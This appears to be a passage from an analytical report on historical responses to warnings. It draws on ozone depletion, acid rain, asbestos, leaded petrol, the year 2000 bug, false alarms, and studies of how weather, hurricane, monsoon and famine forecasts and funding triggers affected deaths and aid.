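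The falling estimates may have mattered little because even the lowest implied enough extra skin cancer to justify giving up spray cans. An academy report of 1982 predicted 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases for every 1% of ozone lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). If these are yearly figures, a 2% loss would mean at least 24,000 extra cases a year, and a 16.5% loss as many as 495,000. The academy's estimates also depended on how much CFC people would go on releasing. By the mid-1980s, use was growing again, and in 1986 an international review led by NASA concluded that continued growth would cause large ozone losses.

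### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985, British scientists led by Joe Farman reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this, and they had hesitated to publish because the result seemed unbelievable. According to Benedick (2005) in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, satellite data had not alerted scientists earlier because the satellites' computers rejected readings so far below the expected range.

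Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate that chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to 2 without any visible effect on ozone, which collapsed once chlorine passed that level. Anyone waiting for measured ozone losses would have seen little reason to act until it was too late to prevent the hole. Earlier in the 1980s talks, American negotiators had cited a new theory of sudden ozone collapse, and European officials had accused them of scare-mongering.

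In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna agreed only to do research and exchange information. Two and a half years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve CFC use by 1998. Sunstein argues that the discovery of the ozone hole transformed the negotiations, partly because it was so vivid.

Benedick, by contrast, recalls that during the talks most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes, and that 30 years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The proof came in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone had fallen over the populated north and that CFCs had caused the hole. Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol six months earlier, although Sunstein counts this report among those that helped lead to it. Parson's history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), also gives the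 hole a smaller role and stresses the expert review of 1986.

The hole could still have influenced people who never cited it. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favor of international limits, and a few months later, in 1987, the US Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Ronald Reagan for aggressive action. Both events followed the discovery of the hole and the 1986 review, so their timing doesn't show which of the two influenced them. The response to the 1988 panel is easier to interpret. DuPont promised within days to stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out entirely by 2000. Both decisions came after the hole had been observed and an explanation for it accepted.

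### Costs, benefits and substitutes

Sunstein's own explanation for the treaty is that the United States expected to gain from it. The figures below are in billions of dollars. The EPA made the Montreal estimates at the time, in 1985 dollars, and the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer made the Kyoto estimates, in 1990 dollars.

| | Montreal, all parties | Montreal, US alone | Kyoto, all parties | Kyoto, US alone |
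|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The EPA expected more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer caused by ozone loss by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50% cut. On its figures, the benefits of the treaty were 170 times the costs. Even if the true benefits had been 99% smaller, they would have exceeded the costs. The benefits of acting alone would have been 65 times the costs, so there was little incentive to free-ride. For Kyoto, the benefits would have had to be 27 times larger to cover the costs. In both cases, the gap between costs and benefits was so large that a somewhat better forecast would not have changed the decision.

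Part of the contrast comes from the methods. The EPA counted cancers over nearly two centuries and used a low discount rate, which gave distant deaths unusual weight. Sunstein acknowledges that a low rate would also greatly raise the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000, so the senators who opposed the Kyoto terms in 1997 could not have read it. Sunstein anticipates this objection and argues that a rough sense of costs and benefits was enough, which is plausible but hard to test. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that the comparison underrates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion.

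The sociologist Reiner Grundmann makes a sharper criticism in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), arguing that cost-benefit analysis did not decide the matter. He says a coalition of scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA and the State Department overcame long resistance from the White House. American manufacturers who wanted their European competitors under the same rules helped the coalition. Grundmann cites Benedick's history of the talks as evidence, but Benedick also calls a study by the president's economic advisers "a major break" in the dispute inside the administration. The coalition seems to have proposed deep cuts, and the economists seem to have made them easier to accept.

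Britain's position is hard to explain by national interest. Its people are as prone to sunburn as Americans, yet its government opposed controls on CFCs. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, was one of the world's largest CFC producers and exported a great deal. Industry was close to governments elsewhere in Europe too, and Benedick's team came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. ICI later saw a market for replacements and changed its position. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes a similar change among the leading chemical firms in general, from opposing a binding treaty to helping make it work.

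When the talks began, those replacements did not exist at a price anybody would pay. DuPont had looked for them in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In June 1986, manufacturers said that safe substitutes might be possible if the price was high enough. A company has no reason to build a factory for an expensive chemical while a cheap one is legal. Parson emphasizes what happened once limits were coming, when the treaty set up panels to report regularly on where CFCs could be replaced, staffed largely by engineers from the industries that used them. AT&T found that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent derived from orange peel. Each discovery like this made the next round of limits easier to accept.

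So regulation was partly responsible for the low cost that Sunstein stresses. Solar power became cheap in a similar way, but with CFCs the process took only a few years and involved a few dozen companies. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the protocol has halted 99% of world production of the chemicals it covers.

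The rich countries that made most CFCs also expected to suffer most of the harm, since light-skinned people get more skin cancer. Legal Planet's *Climate change ozone depletion and the New York Times* (2019) points out that rich countries also have the largest greenhouse gas emissions per person, but climate change is likely to do the worst damage in poor ones. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" with a "rich man's solution". Poorer countries joined after they got ten extra years to comply and, later, money from a special fund. Trade sanctions also made it costly to stay out.

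The United States and Britain took opposing positions on ozone and then reversed them on climate (Orszag and Dinan, 2008, *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*), so neither country was consistently more cautious than the other.

### Acid rain

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and comes down in rain and snow. In 1980, Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program to study the damage for ten years. The program cost about half a billion dollars. Its scientists found that about 4% of the lakes in sensitive regions were acidic and that most forests were unharmed, though high-altitude spruce in the East was damaged.

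In 1990, Congress required power plants to cut their sulfur dioxide emissions by roughly half. The federal research program had little effect on that law, and its final assessment came out after the vote. The politics had changed more than the science. Robert Byrd, the coal-state senator who later sponsored the resolution against Kyoto, had kept acid rain bills from a vote while he was majority leader. In 1989, George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the power plants, replaced him. President George H. W. Bush had promised action during his campaign. Economists had also designed a system of tradable permits, which let plants that could cut emissions cheaply make larger cuts and sell their spare permits. Permits soon sold for much less than most forecasters had expected, partly because railroads had begun to carry low-sulfur coal from Wyoming at low prices.

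The program had also concentrated on what turned out to be the smaller harm. In 2005, Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that by 2010 the law would bring benefits of $122 billion a year at a cost of $3 billion. Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from people living longer because they breathed fewer fine particles, and very little came from lakes and trees. Ten more years of measuring lakes would have made the original forecast more precise, but Congress would not have learned from it about the health benefits, which were the best reason to act.

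West Germany acted earlier, on a forecast that was wrong. In 1981, scientists and magazines warned that acid rain would kill large parts of the country's forests within years. The government, which had opposed international limits, began supporting them in 1982 and the next year ordered large power plants to clean their smoke. Forest losses were far smaller than predicted, and this seems to have been true even before most of the new equipment was running. The policy was probably still good, because it saved lives.

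Expert assessment was more useful to European governments when they negotiated further cuts in the 1990s. A research institute near Vienna had built a computer model that showed how much each country's emissions contributed to acid in each region's soils, and what it would cost to reduce those emissions. Negotiators could use it to answer the questions they had to settle. The American program never had such clearly defined users. *Climate change hazard* compares the chronologies of three atmospheric problems and finds that increasingly strict agreements followed the science relatively soon for acid rain and ozone, but not for climate change.

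### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories published in 2001, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the damage the dust did to workers. By 1918, according to an American insurance statistician, insurers generally declined to cover asbestos workers. Insurers would have had to pay for the illness, and they concluded that the work was dangerous decades before governments did.

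A British government survey in 1930 found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Parliament regulated factory dust the next year, but the rules did not protect builders, shipyard workers or others who handled the finished product. Researchers established the link with lung cancer in 1955 and with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain banned the last forms of asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report.

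The long delay between exposure and illness made it easier for governments to wait. Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after someone breathes in the fibers, so a minister who banned asbestos would lose support at once but prevent deaths only decades later. As with carbon prices, the costs of prevention were clearer and more immediate than the costs of failing to act, which the agency finds is usually the case. In the United States, the law was also an obstacle. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, when nobody seriously disputed that it caused cancer. A court overturned most of the ban in 1991, largely because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last type still in use in the country, until 2024.

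In 1921, General Motors researchers discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the compound. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and the companies suspended sales. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhaust would poison the public so gradually that people would not notice until the fuel was everywhere. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further studies, which were left to the industry for the next 40 years.

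The deaths had drawn attention to the factory, where better ventilation could solve the problem, but Henderson's forecast was about harm in the street. He was right about the kind of harm but gave no figures, and nobody had independent measurements to test his forecast against. Ethanol also prevented knocking, but farmers could make it, while the lead additive was cheap and protected by patents.

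A different pollution law finally began to remove the lead from petrol. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins them, so filling stations had to sell unleaded fuel. The EPA had also ordered a gradual reduction in lead on health grounds in 1973. National surveys showed that lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, in step with the lead in petrol.

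This new evidence did change a decision. The Reagan administration was considering looser limits in 1982, but in 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the remaining lead by about 90%, after its economists calculated that the benefits to children's health and adults' blood pressure would far exceed the cost. Andersen and Clubb observe in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* that policymakers often respond to early warnings only once somebody has estimated what inaction costs. But the EPA also already had the power to act, and refiners already knew how to make unleaded fuel, neither of which had been true in 1925. Leaded petrol for road vehicles became illegal in the United States in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

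### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in 1971. Most organizations did little about it until the mid-1990s, then spent heavily to fix it. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates started at around $300 billion.

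The year 2000 forecast was unusual in having an exact date, which nobody could postpone. It was also easier to test in advance than any other forecast in this section. A bank could set the clock on a copy of its system to January 1, 2000, and watch what happened. Its managers could see their own software fail, so they did not have to trust a model or an outside expert.

The incentives to fix the year 2000 bug were also unusual. Most organizations that paid for repairs were also protecting themselves. A bank whose computers failed, for example, would lose customers and might be sued. American regulators required companies to disclose how prepared they were, and programmers who found the fault generally knew how to repair it.

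Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. The United States lost some intelligence from its spy satellites for a few days, and a laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome. People have argued ever since over whether the money spent on preparing was well spent. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of it was wasted. He pointed out that countries such as Italy, and many small businesses and schools, had done little and had few problems. He thought it would have been cheaper to fix most systems after they failed.

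Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had worked on the problem as a consultant, replied to such arguments that the repairs had removed many serious faults. Countries that started late also benefited from corrected software that suppliers had already developed for customers elsewhere, and some depended less on computers. These points weaken Quiggin's comparison but do not fully refute it, since many unrepaired small systems kept working in countries that used computers heavily. Most likely, testing a bank's ledger or a hospital laboratory was worth the money, but much of the checking of office equipment was not. If so, the forecast correctly identified the fault but overestimated the average damage.

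### Visible events

Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm or discovery a *focusing event* when it pushes an issue onto the political agenda. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why such events often don't change policy. A problem, a workable solution and a favorable political mood develop separately, and policy changes when someone joins them while all three are present. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but policy won't change unless someone already has a solution ready.

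Thomas Birkland tested the idea on disasters and accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). One of his cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled some 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing over an oil spill law for more than a decade, and in 1990 it passed one that required double hulls on tankers. By contrast, at the time of the refinery deaths of 1924, there was no agency to regulate fuel and no organized group that wanted it regulated, and interest faded within two years.

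Visible events also get credit for changes that were already under way. Figures in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* suggest that reactor building in the United States was already declining before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, which many people believe ended it. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they had been planning or building and had cancelled nine. They ordered only 11 more between 1975 and 1978, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly.

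### False alarms

All five harms in this section were real, at least in part, so they may give a misleading idea of how warnings usually turn out. For its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency asked industry for cases of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and received no suitable ones. For the 2013 sequel, Joel Tickner and Steffen Foss Hansen, who had no part in the climate projections above, searched books, articles and websites for alleged cases of overregulation and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist.

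| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that no government acted on | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Precaution that would create another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of American corn and the 1976 swine flu. Critics had listed acid rain, ozone loss and global warming as false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner classified all three as real risks.

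Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Their count shows that critics of regulation often chose bad examples, but it doesn't measure how often precaution is mistaken, because the 88 cases are only the ones that critics complained about. Nobody has drawn up a comparable list of missed dangers. The agency's case histories can't serve as one, because it chose them as examples of missed dangers. Leaving out the cases that Hansen and Tickner could not settle as either real or false raises the share of false alarms to 4 of 32, or one in eight. Their test for a false alarm is also strict, because it is hard to prove that something is harmless, and a rule that costs a hundred times too much for a small but real risk would not count. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they publish the full list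 so that others can try.

The swine flu case is the most instructive, although a virus is not a technology. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Experts unanimously advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million with little debate. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine before reports of a rare nerve disease stopped the program in December.

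This was among the fastest responses to a forecast described here, although the forecast was wrong. The government could act quickly because it had a vaccine and was paying for the response, no industry stood to lose, and everyone could remember the epidemics of 1957 and 1968. The evidence on asbestos was far better, but none of these conditions held.

### Comparing the cases

| Harm | Forecast | Who paid and who would suffer | Substitute or repair | Visible event | Response |
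|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Sound chemistry, unstable estimates, no warning of the hole | A few chemical firms; everyone, especially in rich countries | Easy for sprays, expensive elsewhere at first | Ozone hole, 1985 | US aerosol ban after 4 years, treaty after 13 |
| Acid rain (US) | Good on lakes, poor on deaths | Coal plants and miners; people downwind | Cleaning equipment, low-sulfur coal | None | National limits 10 years after research program began |
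| Asbestos (Britain) | Clear by 1930 | Manufacturers and builders; workers decades later | Other materials, gradually | None | First rules after 33 years, full ban after 101 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | Right about the harm, no figures until much later | Oil and lead companies; mainly children | Ethanol, then better refining | Refinery deaths, 1924 | First federal limits after about 50 years, road ban after 71 |
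| Year 2000 bug | Exact date, uncertain damage | Largely the same organizations | Known repair | None | Most important systems repaired in time |

Societies responded most quickly where precaution was cheap or where those who paid for it would otherwise have suffered the harm. Cost and incentives fit the length of the delay better than the quality of the forecast does. Knowledge about asbestos was the most solid, yet the response was among the slowest, while the aerosol ban came four years after an untested theory. Societies did not need a visible event to act, as the year 2000 repairs show, and such an event was not always enough, as the refinery deaths show.

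Better information still mattered in some of these cases. The 1988 ozone report led governments to replace a 50% cut with a phaseout, and the blood tests and cost estimates of the early 1980s led regulators to replace a proposed loosening of lead limits with a near-ban. In both cases, government already had the legal means to act, industry had a substitute within reach, and the new information bore directly on the decision officials faced. The half-billion-dollar acid rain program produced more research than either, but much less of it bore directly on officials' decisions.

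In a London School of Economics thesis comparing ozone and global warming, Rowlands proposes that an international agreement needs scientific consensus, tolerable domestic costs and a fair division between countries, and that none of these is enough alone. The cases here are consistent with that, but also with several rival theories, because five cases are too few to separate half a dozen possible causes that tend to occur together. Cheap substitutes, for example, both weaken industry's opposition and make politicians more willing to believe a warning.

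The sample is also hand-picked and subject to selective memory, since a chemical that a company quietly withdrew after one bad test would leave no such history. Many of the people who wrote the histories took part in the events. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its authors had strong views, and its chapter on ozone is by Farman, who discovered the hole. The length of each delay also depends on a judgment about which warning to count from. The first British asbestos rules took 33 years counting from Deane's report, but only one year counting from the 1930 survey.

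## Measured effects of better weather, flood and famine forecasts

Weather forecasters issue a new forecast every day, and some are more accurate than others, so economists can compare what happened after good and bad forecasts of similar weather. Nobody can check how a better forecast would have changed the response to asbestos or the ozone hole, because each happened only once. Weather is mostly not a technological harm, but few other fields offer such a direct measure of the value of accuracy and lead time.

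### Deaths after a wrong forecast

*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) compared deaths on days with similar actual temperatures but different forecasts. Simply counting deaths after bad forecasts would prove little, because more people die in extreme heat and cold, and extreme weather may also be harder to predict. For example, two July days in the same county might both average 31°C, one after a forecast of 31°C and the other after a forecast of 29°C. If more people die on the second day, the temperature can't explain the difference.

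Shrader and colleagues used death records for the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 and the National Weather Service's forecasts for the next day. Forecasters had already used whatever they knew, so their remaining errors should be close to random. The results barely changed when the researchers allowed for humidity, wind and air pollution. The table gives the extra deaths per 100,000 people, over six days, for each degree of error. On an average day, about 2.2 people per 100,000 die.

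| Forecast temperature | Each degree too cold | Each degree too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | −0.005 | 0.013 |
| 0 to 15°C | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 15 to 30°C | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Above 30°C | 0.073 | 0.002 |

Forecast errors were harmful when they made extreme weather look mild. In the hottest weather, a forecast one degree too cool added deaths equal to about 3% of an ordinary day's total, while a forecast one degree too hot made almost no difference.

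Forecasts that are too cool cause more deaths than forecasts that are too hot prevent, so the errors do not cancel out over a summer, and more accurate forecasts save lives. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the errors would save 2,200 lives a year. That is less than one in a thousand American deaths, but the forecasts were already good, with a typical error of little more than one degree.

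On hot days with the same actual temperature, a forecast one degree higher led people to spend about 40 minutes less on leisure and raised household electricity use by 0.14%. Official heat warnings explained little of the forecasts' effect on deaths. Most of it seems to have come from ordinary people who saw the forecast and decided for themselves to take precautions.

Acting on a forecast can mean cancelling an outing or paying a higher electricity bill. After accounting for such losses, Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving forecast errors would be worth $2.1 billion a year, about a tenth of the value they place on the lives saved.

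### Hurricanes

Hurricane preparation also depends on officials, who must order and pay for evacuations. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) examined the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. They reconstructed the winds forecast for each county one to three days ahead, then compared counties that had similar wind and rain but different forecast errors.

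Counties forecast to get hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protective work, such as evacuations and temporary levees. When the forecast underestimated a county's wind speed by 10 meters per second, the hurricane did $220 million more damage there than it would have after a perfect forecast. Few errors were that large; their standard deviation was 2.6 meters per second.

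After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 killed at least 5,200 people, Congress ordered a program to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in predicted wind speed shrank by 0.4% a year before the program began in 2007 and by 3% a year afterward. Molina and Rudik estimate that the improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. The program cost about $250 million from 2009 to 2019, about one-eighth of the estimated saving from a single average hurricane.

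The size of the saving is uncertain. Molina and Rudik estimated it at 23% in an earlier version of their paper. They had no separate data on storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. The federal spending records are undated, so some of the "protective" money may have paid for search and rescue after the storm arrived. The agency that issues the forecasts also funded the research. The benefit would exceed the cost even if the true saving were only a fifth as large.

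### Earlier but less accurate warnings

Forecasters often must choose between warning early and waiting until they are surer. In *The Value of Forecast Improvements*, Anand (2023) measured this trade-off using official advisories for snow, ice and blizzards, along with police records of road crashes. The data covered 734 counties in 11 American states from 2008 to 2018. Advisories tend to come earlier for severe storms, so Anand compared days in the same county, year and month, and allowed for both the predicted and the actual weather.

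Each extra hour of notice reduced that day's crashes by about 0.5%. For the middle half of advisories, ranked by length of notice, the reduction ranged from about 8% to 16%. Earlier advisories were less accurate about snowfall amounts, but typical errors changed the number of crashes by less than 5%, and some of that change came from crashes shifting from one day to another.

Mobile phone data showed that people visited fewer places when an advisory came earlier. Tracking devices on snowplows in Iowa showed that road crews also did more work, some of it on the previous day. The published version of *Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter?* (Anand, 2025) reports that the benefit of an extra hour does not shrink as notice grows.

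Longer notice can't help with every hazard. Anand cites a study of tornadoes by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter suggesting that, once there is a warning, longer notice does not reduce injuries or deaths. A family may need only minutes to reach a cellar, but a road crew can use another hour to spread salt. Extra notice is useful as long as people still have preparations to make, which fits Millner and Heyen's finding that the most valuable lead time depends on how hard it is to adjust.

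### Telling farmers when the monsoon will start

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Telangana, a state in southern India, in which the researchers chose who received which forecast. None of the researchers discussed above could do this. Farmers in Telangana must decide how much land to prepare before they know when the monsoon will begin, and a late start means a worse harvest. Some farmers expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others did.

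The researchers randomly chose 100 villages to receive a forecast about 40 days ahead, 100 to receive nothing and 50 to be offered insurance. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by a network of economists who run such experiments, the forecast was that the monsoon would likely start between June 11 and 19, pause for about ten days and then continue.

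The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. In villages that received the forecast, farmers' expectations moved 26% closer to the actual date.

| What the farmer had expected | Land under cultivation | Overall farm investment |
|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | Down 22% | Down slightly, but not clearly different from zero |
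| Average monsoon | No change | No change |
| Late monsoon | Up 21% | Up 0.31 standard deviations |

The farmers in the middle group received the same accurate forecast as everyone else but had no reason to change their plans. Averaging the three groups would have hidden most of the effect, because some farmers planted more and others less. Across all the forecast villages, food consumption per person rose by 7%, and an overall welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations. The effect on profits was harder to measure because floods damaged many fields in July.

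The experiment took place in a single season, and the forecast was right. Tests on past weather suggest that the forecast is right about 73% of the time, so in roughly one year in four some farmers would plant too much or too little because of it. A full estimate of its value would have to subtract the losses from those years. The researchers delivered the forecast in person, with the backing of a respected agricultural institute, which probably made it easier to believe.

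The study compared having a forecast with having none. On the value of accuracy, Burlig and colleagues cite indirect evidence from Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry, who found that the Indian government's older forecast of total monsoon rain was very inaccurate and that a good one could bring very large gains. In 2025 the government backed a much larger effort. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues report in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) that 38 million farmers were sent monsoon forecasts made with AI weather models, and that these forecasts correctly predicted an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance.

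### Disasters that forecasters saw coming

Better forecasts helped in all these cases, but people were already able to respond to them. In many of the worst disasters, they were not. Coughlan de Perez, Berse and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from the past in moving to the future*, reviewed accounts of the six deadliest weather disasters from 2000 to mid-2022, and six of the costliest. These are the deadliest:

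| Disaster | Reported deaths | Forecast | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Nargis, Myanmar, 2008 | 138,000 | Accurate about where it would land; India warned Myanmar's government | Few warnings reached the public, and there were few shelters |
| European heatwave, 2003 | 64,000 | Forecasters predicted the weather pattern behind it | People had advice but were unprepared |
| Russian heatwave, 2010 | 56,000 | No strong signal in the seasonal forecast | Short-term forecasts were not easily available, and hospitals lacked air conditioning |
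| Somali drought, 2010–11 | 20,000 to 250,000 | Months ahead | Aid came late, and agencies lacked access |
| Typhoon Haiyan, Philippines, 2013 | Over 7,000 | Storm surge warning two days ahead | Many people did not know what "storm surge" meant |
| Floods in northern India, 2013 | 6,000 | Extreme rain predicted a day ahead, but not where | The state issued its alert more than 30 hours after the forecasters' |

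In some of the costliest disasters, many people received no warning or did not know how to respond to one. After the German floods of 2021, about a third of the people who answered an online survey said they had received no warning. Of those who were warned, 85% did not expect very severe flooding and 46% did not know what to do. Thailand's floods of 2011 were different because the country had no real-time flood warning system, and government agencies gave changing advice.

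Coughlan de Perez and colleagues conclude that more accurate forecasts are unlikely to bring major benefits until communication and the ability to respond improve. Their sample exaggerates the support for this conclusion because it excludes storms in which a good forecast kept deaths low. Molina and Rudik avoid that problem by including every hurricane that struck, and they find that more accurate forecasts have been very valuable in a country with evacuation plans and emergency funds.

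Hurricane Katrina in 2005 supports both conclusions. Forecasters predicted a powerful storm near New Orleans, and public warnings were widespread three days ahead, but evacuation plans were inadequate and rescuers lacked boats. The storm also strengthened more than expected just before landfall, so the forecasts underestimated the winds in the counties along its path.

### Why donors waited in Somalia

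The Somali famine of 2011 is the clearest case of a good forecast that brought almost no response. According to *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey 2012), a report for the British research institute Chatham House, two monitoring organizations published 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings in the year before the famine. They warned first that poor rains between April and June could lead to an extreme crisis, and later that famine was possible, but funding stayed almost flat.

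On July 20, 2011, the UN declared a famine. Donors had provided $309 million in the previous seven months, and they provided another $316 million in the next month, but tens of thousands of people had already died. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people.

Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning systems. Officials told him that preventing a famine brought little credit, and that releasing money early might damage their careers if the famine never came, because others could easily trace the waste to them. If they waited and people died, the blame was spread more widely.

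The cost-loss rule shows how far these incentives can distort a decision. Suppose an official's career suffers by 10 if she pays for a famine that never comes, but by only 2 if a famine arrives before the money. With a probability of famine p, she will pay early only if

10 × (1 − p) < 2 × p

She will therefore act only if the forecast probability is above 83%. Forecasters can rarely be that sure months before the rains are due, and by the time they are that sure, it is too late to prevent the worst. If she faced equal blame for acting unnecessarily and for failing to act, she would act at any probability above 50%, even if the forecast were no better.

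Aid agency staff in Kenya hoped that the next rains would make a response unnecessary. In one agency, local staff delayed raising the alarm because they feared overspending their budgets, unaware that the agency had funds to cover the extra spending. Some warnings went by email to managers who might receive a hundred messages a day, and nobody was clearly responsible for making a decision.

Bailey judged that politics mattered even more. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the famine area and had banned many aid organizations. Donor governments also had anti-terrorism rules meant to keep aid from reaching the group. Aid groups had wanted assurances about these rules for months, but the United States eased its rules only in August 2011, about two weeks after the famine declaration. The change therefore seems to have been a response to the visible famine rather than to the forecast.

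Bailey notes that donors had responded to earlier failures by investing in better warning systems, assuming that more reliable information would lead to earlier action. The systems improved, but the delays continued.

### The response in 2017

Somalia faced another severe drought in 2016 and 2017. In January 2017, one of the same monitoring organizations warned that famine was possible. This time, donors provided several hundred million dollars in the first half of the year, agencies quickly expanded food aid and cash payments, and the UN never declared a famine. Abdihamid Warsame and colleagues estimated that the crisis still caused about 45,000 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, far fewer than the earlier one.

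The warnings in 2011 had been good enough to act on, so better forecasting is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 2011 and 2017. By 2017, Al Shabaab had lost many towns, and Somalia had an internationally recognized government that asked for help. Many officials also remembered 2011 and did not want to repeat it. But food prices had been unusually high in 2011, so the response may not explain all of the difference in deaths.

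### Triggers that release money

One remedy is to decide in advance what forecast will be enough to act on. A *trigger* is a rule that starts a planned action when a forecast or measurement passes a set level. *Forecasting hazards, averting disasters* (Wilkinson, Weingärtner and colleagues, 2018) describes more than 25 schemes that link forecasts to early action, many of them with triggers. A typical scheme has a threshold, a plan for what to do when the forecast crosses it, and money already available.

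In Peru, the Red Cross prepares for extreme rain in stages. A seasonal forecast triggers one set of preparations, and forecasts for the coming month and the coming days trigger others. The Red Cross can therefore take cheap steps while the forecast is still uncertain and leave expensive ones until later.

If a relief fund pays whenever the chance of a severe flood reaches 50%, and the forecasts are well calibrated, up to half of its payments will be for floods that never happen. The donors accept this when they approve this trigger, so nobody has to defend each false alarm. The trigger also makes accuracy more useful, because more accurate forecasts let the fund reach more of the people who will be flooded without making more wasted payments.

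In July 2020, when forecasts showed that the Jamuna River in Bangladesh was about to flood, the UN's World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues compared recipients with similar households that had not received the money. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets.

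The researchers did not assign the payments at random. They also compared early payments with no payments, so their results can't show whether the same payment would have helped as much after the flood.

A later experiment directly tested the timing of cash aid. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, researchers randomly divided villages in Bangladesh and Nepal into two groups. Households in one group received cash within days of a flood, and those in the other received the same amount a month to six weeks later.

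Before the second group was paid, households in the first group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of food consumption and had fewer symptoms of depression. Once both groups had the money, their food consumption was similar. By the final survey, up to six months after the later payment, the researchers found no differences between them.

The institute reasonably calls this a better overall path for the early group, since those households were hungry for less time and were no worse off later. But the experiment gives no sign that early cash prevented lasting losses. The early payments also came after the flooding had begun, so the experiment is better evidence for quick relief than for acting before a disaster.

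Triggers are also hard to use where the need is greatest. Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues (2026), in *The long road to acting ahead*, report that early action schemes struggle in places with conflict, weak institutions or little data. A trigger could have released money for Somalia in 2011, but aid agencies would still have needed al Shabaab to let them in.

### Do voters reward preparation?

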